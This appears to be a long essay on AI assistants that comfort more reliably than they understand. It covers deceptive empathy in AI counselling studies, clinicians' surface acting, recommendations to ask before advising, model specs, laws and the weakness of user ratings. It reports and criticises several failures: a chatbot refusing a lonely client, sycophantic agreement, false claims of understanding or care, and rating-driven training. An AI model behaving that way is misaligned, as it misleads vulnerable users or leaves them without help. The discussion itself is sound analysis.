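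Another objection is that users may wrong themselves. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026) argues that people who treat chatbots much as they treat other moral agents may fail to respect themselves, because chatbots can't respect them in return. This may apply to someone who begs a chatbot for forgiveness. Typing "thank you" or telling a program about a bad day is less obviously degrading, since people talk to their cats and write in diaries without losing any dignity.

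Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, question how much genuineness matters. They imagine a robot that frowns and then attacks whoever is nearest. People nearby have reason to back away when it frowns, whether or not it is angry, because the frown reliably predicts an attack. Díaz and Blatter discuss how people should react to a machine's emotions, but the idea also applies to comfort. Users have some reason to value an assistant's words of concern if those words reliably come with careful questions and a willingness to say unwelcome things. If the assistant only ever agrees, users are relying on attention and candor that it isn't providing. Díaz and Blatter add that an intention to manipulate can still be a reason not to respond.

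### "Deceptive empathy" in AI counselling

Iftikhar and colleagues treat expressions of empathy as a possible breach of professional ethics. Over 18 months, they observed seven trained peer counsellors who wrote therapy instructions for language models and tested them in 110 sessions, with themselves as the clients. Three licensed psychologists also assessed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied as the counsellor to real clients' messages from published transcripts. From this material, the researchers listed 15 ethical violations. One is "deceptive empathy", which covers phrases such as "I see you" and "I understand". Another is posing as a companion to build a therapeutic relationship.

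In a simulated session with a client whose mother had died, the model wrote "Oh, dear friend. I see you" and told the client that it could "wholeheartedly empathize". These statements go well beyond "That sounds hard" because they claim friendship and shared feeling, which a grieving person might badly want to believe.

But the researchers' reason is too broad. They say a model is necessarily deceptive when it refers to itself, because it has no self to refer to. That would also make "I can't open that file" deceptive. An earlier paper on the project, *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), similarly says that an AI counsellor can't truthfully say "I'm sorry that happened". For many people, though, that phrase is a courtesy, not a report of sorrow. When a customer has lost a card, a bank clerk can say it without lying.

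The practitioners didn't want chatbots to be cold. In one simulated session, a client wrote of feeling lonely and depressed, and the model replied that it couldn't help and suggested talking to a professional. A psychologist called this abandonment, and thought the model should have given the client a crisis line number "with empathy and compassion" and explained the limits of its training. That is hard to do without any words of concern, so banning them all would go too far.

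Other items on the list concern understanding and seem more serious. The models kept classifying quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking". They failed to retain what clients had told them earlier, and answered someone's distress about breaking family rules with general remarks about self-worth. "I understand" would be false after such replies even if the model had a self and felt deep concern.

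The study doesn't show how common such failures are today. The models ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2, and the practitioners were looking for faults. In the simulated sessions, the client couldn't answer the model's reply, so the model had no chance to correct itself.

### Doctors who act concerned

Human professionals also show concern that they don't feel at the time. In *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship*, Larson and Yao (2005) describe empathy as part of a doctor's emotional labour, the work of managing one's feelings and how one shows them. They say doctors can do this through deep acting, using imagination and memory to bring about real empathy before showing it, or through surface acting, showing empathy they don't feel.

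Larson and Yao prefer deep acting but accept surface acting when a doctor can't genuinely empathize. The University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005) gives the example of a doctor whose values differ entirely from the patient's, and quotes Larson saying that showing empathy is "part of the physician's job". Medical schools now teach some of the outward signs of empathy. Students learn to sit beside patients, make eye contact and touch a shoulder in comfort, according to Vinson and Underman's *Clinical Empathy as Emotional Labor in Medical Work* (2025).

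Rogers's demand for genuineness seems to rule out surface acting, which is a front. It probably doesn't rule out deep acting, because a doctor who has worked to imagine a patient's fear is no longer pretending. But Rogers was describing what he thought therapy needs to work, not what makes a remark a lie. Kaptchuk's acupuncturists followed a script, and their patients still felt better. A therapist who puts on a concerned face after a bad night might fall short of Rogers's standard without deceiving the client about anything important.

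One reason is that the tired doctor usually acts on what they say and is accountable for it. A doctor who says "I'm worried about that lump" in a flat mood will still order the scan, and can get into trouble for failing to. *Why care resists coding* argues that current medical AI can't take the clinician's place in the relationship with the patient, because nobody can hold it answerable as they can a clinician. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people can't help treating a chatbot's imitation of speech as assertions and promises, but that it is unclear who is responsible for keeping them. For example, "I'm here for you" sounds like a promise, but the company could shut the service down next month.

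So the comparison with doctors excuses polite phrases of concern more readily than promises. It also doesn't excuse everything doctors do. Larson and Yao would allow surface acting when a doctor can't immediately understand the patient, emotionally or intellectually. Pretending to understand a patient's feelings may be harmless, but a doctor who pretends to follow a confusing account of chest pain, instead of asking another question, may miss a heart attack.

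### What users believe, and what they reveal

Many users seem to know that an assistant may not care about them, and confide in it anyway. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. The participants described five parts of empathy: understanding, sharing a feeling ("resonating"), caring, expressing support, and helping. Almost all regarded AI empathy as a simulation. Most thought chatbots couldn't share feelings or care, but could understand, express support, and help.

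Almost all participants said they told a chatbot more when it seemed empathic, and some described grief or trauma. One man found it easier to confide in ChatGPT because it lacked genuine empathy, which made him feel less embarrassed. But a woman said she would be less open about her trauma if a chatbot seemed fake or robotic.

These users may have had an illusion, though not the one that worries Turkle. One participant felt "seen and understood" because a chatbot had named the underlying reasons for their feelings without being told, but nobody checked whether those reasons were right. Forer's students felt similarly understood by their personality sketches, even though every student had received the same one.

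Warm replies can also give people a false sense of privacy. A few participants assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would protect their information better. One pointed out that the law requires health professionals to keep information confidential, but he didn't know who might read what he typed to a chatbot. Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy in these conversations.

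Sympathy sometimes made people suspicious. One participant felt manipulated when a chatbot responded to his irritation about an error instead of fixing the error, and another said a similar experience made her less open.

The researchers interviewed only people who had used a chatbot for therapy or companionship and had already found one empathic, so the results can't show what share of users hold these beliefs. Participants also described their behaviour from memory, so the study can't prove that empathy caused them to reveal more. It does show that a person can trust an assistant's understanding without believing that it cares.

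### Can an assistant honestly say that it has no feelings?

An assistant could easily avoid false claims of feeling by denying that it has any feelings. Many writers already deny that assistants have them. *Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* (2026) argues that AI can't experience empathy because it lacks consciousness and emotions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* states that language models have no emotions and don't care whether a user is suffering.

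They may be right, but nobody has a test that could settle it. The answer also depends on what an emotion is. Díaz and Blatter explain that some theories identify emotions with changes in the body, such as a racing heart, and others with judgements, such as seeing something as dangerous. An AI could more easily have the judgement than the racing heart. This doesn't show that today's assistants feel anything, or even that they are as likely to as not. But an assistant that says "I have no feelings whatsoever" is claiming more than anyone knows.

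An assistant's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any, because it learned to write from people who often describe their feelings, and its developers can train it to claim feelings or deny them. Cao and colleagues take a cautious approach, studying the empathy users perceive without judging whether the systems have any.

Uncertainty doesn't make every claim equally acceptable. "I feel your pain" is misleading because the assistant has no good grounds for saying it, and a lonely user might base a friendship on it. Other claims are plainly false. An assistant has never lain awake before a meeting or lost a father, and it can't have worried about the user between conversations if nothing was running then.

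In most conversations, an assistant can express empathy without mentioning its inner life, since a phrase like "That sounds hard" is about the user's situation. If someone sincerely asks whether it cares, an honest answer would be that it is an AI, that nobody knows for certain whether systems like it feel anything, and that what it says about its own feelings is weak evidence. It could add that it will try to be useful, if it does behave that way. This answer is less comforting than "Of course I care", and some people would find it cold, but a user who sincerely asks probably wants to know.

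### Is a false claim to have understood worse?

Suppose one assistant tells the sleepless man that it cares about him when it doesn't, and another tells him that it understands his situation when it knows only about his sleep. Both deceive him, but the second deception seems more likely to affect his decision about the inspections.

In the earlier model of comfort and guidance, whether advice was worth following depended on how likely the helper was to have understood the problem. If the helper says "I understand", the man will think the chance is high. If the helper says "You've told me about your sleep, but I don't know what's behind it", he learns that it may be low, so he can hold off or explain more. An honest statement about the helper's feelings wouldn't give him this information. The results of Rubin and of Cao and their colleagues also suggest that a false claim of understanding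 loses less of its effect than a false claim of feeling when the helper is labeled as an AI.

There is still little direct evidence that such claims change what people do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) suggests that an "illusion of understanding" may affect how users judge the quality of advice, but presents this as a question for controlled studies.

A good argument on the other side is that a false belief that somebody cares may never be tested, whereas people can discover that a helper has misunderstood them when its advice fails or its summary is wrong. A widower who thinks a chatbot loves him could spend years with it and turn down invitations from people who might have come to love him. Even if he was happy and never found out, many people would say he had been wronged, as they would if his only friend turned out to be an actor his children were paying.

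Pretended care can also affect what people do, since someone who believes a helper is on their side may stop looking for mistakes. But misunderstanding is often innocent. Every helper gets people wrong sometimes, and a therapist who sincerely thinks she has understood isn't lying.

That last point is less of an excuse for an assistant that says "I understand" out of habit before asking anything, because it could easily have checked whether it did. For someone who knows that the helper is an AI and faces a decision that is hard to undo, a false claim of understanding is worse than a pretence of care. The pretence of care is probably worse for someone like the widower, who has no decision to make and is slowly giving up other company.

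## What should an assistant do when it comforts more reliably than it understands?

An assistant that is better at comforting people than at understanding them should offer comfort freely, find out what is wrong before giving advice that could hurt them, and say when it is guessing. This is partly a judgement. No trials seem to compare such an assistant with one that is equally warm but never checks whether it understands, so the evidence comes mainly from research on human therapists and experiments on sycophantic AI.

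### Six recommendations

| What the assistant should do | Evidence or judgement? |
|---|---|
| Ask before giving advice that could do harm | Judgement, because the right advice often depends on facts the user hasn't mentioned |
| Word a guess more tentatively the further it goes beyond what the user said | Some evidence, from recordings of human therapy |
| Invite correction and notice lukewarm agreement | Some evidence, from the same recordings and from studies of repaired ruptures |
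| Comfort users without endorsing their whole account | Experimental evidence that one-sided support makes people less willing to repair a quarrel |
| Say what it can't know | Judgement |
| Pass people on when a mistake would be costly | Judgement |

An assistant should ask first because the same message can have many causes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 people who all send the same message. Suppose they all write that they have slept badly since a promotion. Perhaps 600 doubt themselves, 350 have too much work, and 50 have discovered something wrong, like the sleepless man. Confidence exercises would suit only the 600 who doubt themselves. Asking "What's on your mind when you can't sleep?" would suit all of them, though it adds one message to the conversation.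 An assistant can still suggest a regular bedtime without asking first, since that advice does little harm if it's wrong.

The further a guess goes beyond the user's words, the more tentative it should be. "You've hardly slept since the promotion" only repeats what the man said and needs no hedge. "It sounds as if Sundays are bad because Monday is coming" goes a little further. "I'm only guessing, but is something at work on your conscience?" goes much further, and would be presumptuous without "I'm only guessing."

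*Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* advises therapists on tentative wording and lukewarm agreement. The advice comes from 21 studies of recorded conversations, covering about 1,150 segments of therapy. These studies can't show that checking leads to better outcomes. Applying the advice to typed conversations takes further judgement, because an assistant can't hear a sigh. The nearest equivalent may be "I suppose", "sort of", or a reply that addresses only half of the assistant's guess.

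An assistant can accept that someone is hurt without accepting their explanation of who is to blame. It can also comfort people without saying anything false. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks if they could have done something differently after their pet died of a preventable illness. They don't want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done, but it could say that things look clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared.

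Comfort can also do harm. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) warns that chatbots may reinforce reassurance-seeking in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone who asks for the tenth time whether they left the stove on may feel relieved when told it's surely fine, then need to ask again. An assistant that notices this could acknowledge that the doubt is frightening and gently point out that more reassurance may prolong the doubt.

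When an assistant lacks information, it should say what is missing. If it says "I don't know how dangerous the missed inspections are," the man knows what to find out. "I'm only an AI and can make mistakes" applies equally to every message, so it doesn't help him judge any particular piece of advice.

When the assistant refers someone to another helper, it should choose one who can help with the actual problem. The sleepless man may need an employment lawyer more than a therapist, and the assistant can't know this until it asks what is wrong.

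### One conversation, two ways

Suppose the man tells two assistants that he has hardly slept since his promotion and feels sick every Sunday evening. The first replies, "I'm so sorry. I completely understand how overwhelming this is. You're clearly afraid of not living up to the new role. Try writing down three things you did well each day." The sympathy is fine, but the assistant doesn't yet know enough to say it completely understands. It also states a guess about his fear as fact, then bases its advice on that guess.

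"I suppose so," the man answers. "I keep going over my predecessor's files." The assistant says this makes total sense, the files are feeding his self-doubt, and he deserves a few weeks away from them. It has missed the lukewarm "I suppose so" and treated a new fact as support for its first idea. Its advice is also riskier now, because the files contain the evidence about the inspections.

The man thanks the assistant and says he feels better. "You've got this," it replies. "I'm always here for you." The company may not keep that promise. The assistant still hasn't asked him any questions, but he will probably give it five stars if the app requests a rating.

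The second assistant is just as warm, but it checks its understanding. It first replies, "That sounds miserable, and it must be hard to start every week already tired. What's usually on your mind on Sunday evenings?" The comfort stays close to what he wrote. The question is easy to answer and doesn't suggest a cause.

When he mentions the files, the assistant says, "I could be wrong about this. Are you worried about doing the job as well as your predecessor did, or is something in the files bothering you?" Both possibilities go beyond what he has said, so the assistant presents them as guesses. Offering two lets him reject one without contradicting the assistant.

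"Sort of the second one," he answers. The assistant says it may not have understood him yet. It asks what is bothering him and says he needn't go into detail. If it had ignored the "sort of", it might have given him tips on organizing a messy filing system. The man tells it about the inspections and asks whether to report them.

"No wonder Sundays are so hard," the assistant replies. "I only know what you've told me, so I can't judge how dangerous this is or how well the law would protect you. Could anyone get hurt if this waits?" The assistant comforts him without declaring the predecessor guilty, since there could be an explanation neither of them knows. It first asks whether anyone could get hurt because the answer determines how urgent the matter is.

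If he says yes or doesn't know, the assistant should urge him to contact someone who can check and stop the work straight away. If he is sure nobody is in danger, it could suggest keeping a dated note of what he found and speaking to an employment lawyer or a whistleblowing advice service. It could also offer to help him prepare his questions, so that the referral doesn't end its help.

This is an invented conversation, so it doesn't prove that checking works. A real man might have closed the app after the second question.

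### Objections

Hedging can make an assistant seem cold. Someone whose father has just died doesn't want to hear that the assistant could be mistaken about how sad this is. But the recommendation is to hedge guesses, which don't include sympathy for a death. Askell and colleagues likewise list unnecessary disclaimers and caveats among the faults they want Claude to avoid. Some people will still prefer an assistant that sounds sure of itself, and tentative wording won't necessarily seem more empathic.

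Questions can also burden people in distress, such as someone who can barely type at three in the morning. The assistant should ask one question at a time, and none if the answer wouldn't change how it helps, as with the widow who may only want company. It should also ask only for what it needs because questions draw out private information, which the American Psychological Association advises people to be extremely cautious about sharing with chatbots.

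The earlier model of comfort and guidance gives a rough idea of when a question is worth asking. Suppose asking raises the chance of understanding from 0.6 to 0.8 but drives some people away, and those who leave get neither benefit nor harm. If wrong advice does 6 units of harm, asking is better however many people leave, because a warm helper who doesn't ask does harm on average. If wrong advice does only 0.5 units of harm, asking is better only if fewer than about 23% leave.

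The most serious objection is that many users have no other help, so an assistant that holds back whenever it is unsure could leave them with none. Advice to talk to a professional doesn't help someone who can't get an appointment. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that some young people may have no other private or safe outlet, for example because their home is unsafe.

Someone who has no other help also has nobody to notice if the assistant gets something wrong. This makes understanding more important, so the assistant should stay in the conversation, ask more questions, and suggest steps that are easy to undo. It could also help the person think of somebody they haven't considered, such as a school nurse, a union representative or a cousin. In an emergency, it should give crisis contacts even if it doesn't know whether the person will use them.

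### What developers and psychologists recommend

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, lists misunderstanding a task as a risk (OpenAI, 2025). Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. Personal advice can go wrong in a similar way, except that the user carries out the mistake.

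OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation. The table below relies on Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* for the headings of an earlier version of the Model Spec, from February 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | American Psychological Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous | State assumptions, and ask when appropriate | Research how to make AI better at recognising and stating the limits of its knowledge |
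| Flattery | No empty validation or white lies | No sycophancy | Limit sycophancy, and don't validate delusions |
| Professional help | Suggest it by default, but let users turn this off if there are no signs of risk | Support users in mental health discussions, but don't give regulated advice | Use chatbots alongside professional care, not instead of it |
| Attachment | Support users while showing care about their having other sources of support | Don't optimise for revenue or for time that doesn't benefit the user | Limit memory and human-like features, and suggest breaks |

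Anthropic and the American Psychological Association differ most over professional help. Askell and colleagues give "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a bad rule. They fear that a model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the user might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. The association wants clear, prominent notices that a chatbot can't replace a qualified professional. An assistant could satisfy both by keeping the notice on screen and recommending a professional in the conversation only when there is a reason to.

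The association's advice to limit memory involves a harder trade-off. The association hopes to prevent the illusion of a continuous relationship, but an assistant that forgets the man's inspections will have to ask about them again or go back to guessing. One that remembers them could use them to help him, though he might become more attached to it. Letting users see and correct what the assistant remembers would at least reduce the risk that it preserves a misunderstanding.

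OpenAI also ranks the instructions in its documents. In the February 2025 version, the rule against sycophancy was a "user-level" default, and asking clarifying questions was a "guideline". OpenAI explains that only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, whereas context alone can shift a guideline. So the assistant could ask fewer questions because a user sounded impatient, even if the user never requested this. That is risky when the user is about to resign, though reasonable when they want a recipe.

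These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies say the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI says the Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off", which the first assistant achieved with the sleepless man. But Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider people's long-term well-being too, and the first assistant failed by that standard.

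The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, a press release from June 2026, recommends that users check health information with a practitioner and ask the AI to challenge their thinking. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* includes organising thoughts and preparing for appointments among suitable uses. This advice is sensible, but users who already feel understood may see no reason to ask the AI to challenge them.

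Practitioners worry about clinical oversight as well as individual replies. Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, reports a British Psychological Society survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, in which 88% had concerns about the lack of clinical oversight and 87% about inaccurate information. One said that people may turn to AI because it feels "safer". These figures don't show how often the practitioners' clients come to harm.

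### What the law covers

Current laws mostly deal with disclosure, crises and who may offer therapy. The table describes several as originally passed, with the date each took effect.

| Law | Disclosure of being an AI | Quality of understanding or help |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's law on mental health chatbots (May 2025) | Before first use, after a week without use, and whenever the user asks | Indirect: offers companies a defence against some legal claims if they involve licensed therapists and test for safety |
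| Illinois's law on AI in therapy (August 2025) | Not its main concern | Indirect: only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they can't leave therapeutic conversations or decisions to AI |
| New York's law on AI companions (November 2025) | At the start and at least every three hours | Only in a crisis: companies need a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services |
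| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots (January 2026) | If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, with reminders every three hours for known minors | Only in a crisis: companies need a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts |
| California's AB 489 (January 2026) | AI can't imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice | Not covered |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (August 2026) | Unless it is obvious | Not covered |

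None of these laws sets a general standard for how well an assistant must understand a user. The first assistant in the invented conversation could follow every disclosure rule and still send the man away from the files. The crisis procedures require some understanding, since a system must recognise that someone may be suicidal, but they wouldn't help someone whose assistant has merely misread his problem at work.

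Illinois uses a professional licence as a stand-in for quality. Its law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a company may feel safer offering general tips than asking careful questions and tailoring its advice. New York's definition of an AI companion covers systems that ask unprompted questions about emotions, remember the user, and keep up a personal dialogue. Neither law bans asking the man what happens on Sunday evenings, but a cautious company might remove such questions, and its assistant would understand less.

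The American Psychological Association has called for independent audits of the safety and effectiveness of mental health AI before release. Such audits could also test for understanding, but the recommendation doesn't legally bind developers.

### Why user ratings are a poor target

User ratings measure whether people feel helped, not whether the assistant understood them. Suppose 100 people rate each of two assistants out of 5. The first guesses straight away and misreads 40 people, only 10 of whom notice. It averages 4.5 from the 60 people it understood, 4.2 from the 30 who don't notice the mistake, and 2 from the 10 who do, for an overall average of 4.16.

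The second assistant asks questions and misreads only 15 people. The 85 it understood find the questions slightly tiresome and rate it 4.2, and the other 15 rate it 3.2, for an average of 4.05. Training on these ratings would therefore favour the first assistant, although it misreads more than twice as many people. With other numbers the second could score higher, but we still couldn't tell from the ratings alone which assistant understood more people.

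Feeling supported also doesn't rule out harm. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 American psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had patients who felt supported or validated by one, 36% had patients who were becoming dependent, and 15% had patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, and only about 6% of the psychologists invited completed the survey. The results can't establish how common the harm is or whether the chatbots caused it.

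Time spent with an assistant is no better a target. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* quotes the objection that optimising for engagement is "a different metric than optimizing for patient care".

### Measuring understanding and later outcomes

OpenAI has released a set of tests that uses short scenarios to check whether its models follow the Model Spec. Tests like these can catch flattery or a missing question, but they can't show whether an assistant understood a real person or whether its advice worked out. Other measures could come closer:

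- **Hidden facts.** An actor or a simulated user has a problem with one crucial fact missing from the first message, and reveals it only in response to a relevant question. Researchers record whether the assistant finds the fact before giving advice that depends on it.
- **Correction.** The actor responds to a wrong guess with "I suppose so". Researchers check whether the assistant notices and changes its mind.
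- **Private accounts.** Real users write down what is troubling them before the conversation, without showing the assistant. Afterwards, judges compare this with the assistant's summary, much as researchers do when they measure empathic accuracy.
- **Confidence.** Researchers compare how firmly the assistant worded its guesses with how often they were right. Guesses it presents as certain should be right more often than those it presents as possible.

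Training an assistant on any one of these measures alone could teach it bad habits. For example, an assistant that asked everyone ten questions would find most of the hidden facts but exhaust its users. The tests should therefore include users with nothing more to reveal, such as the widow who wants company, and count unnecessary questions as errors. Private accounts have a different weakness, because users can misjudge their own problems.

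To measure outcomes, researchers need to contact people weeks or months later. They could ask about symptoms, time spent with others, what people decided to do, and whether they regret it. They should include people who stopped using the assistant, since it may have misled some of them. The American Psychological Association also recommends that developers have people continually review a representative sample of conversations. This could reveal dangerous replies that users had rated highly, but reviewers who see only the conversation would not know about the inspections if the man never mentioned them.
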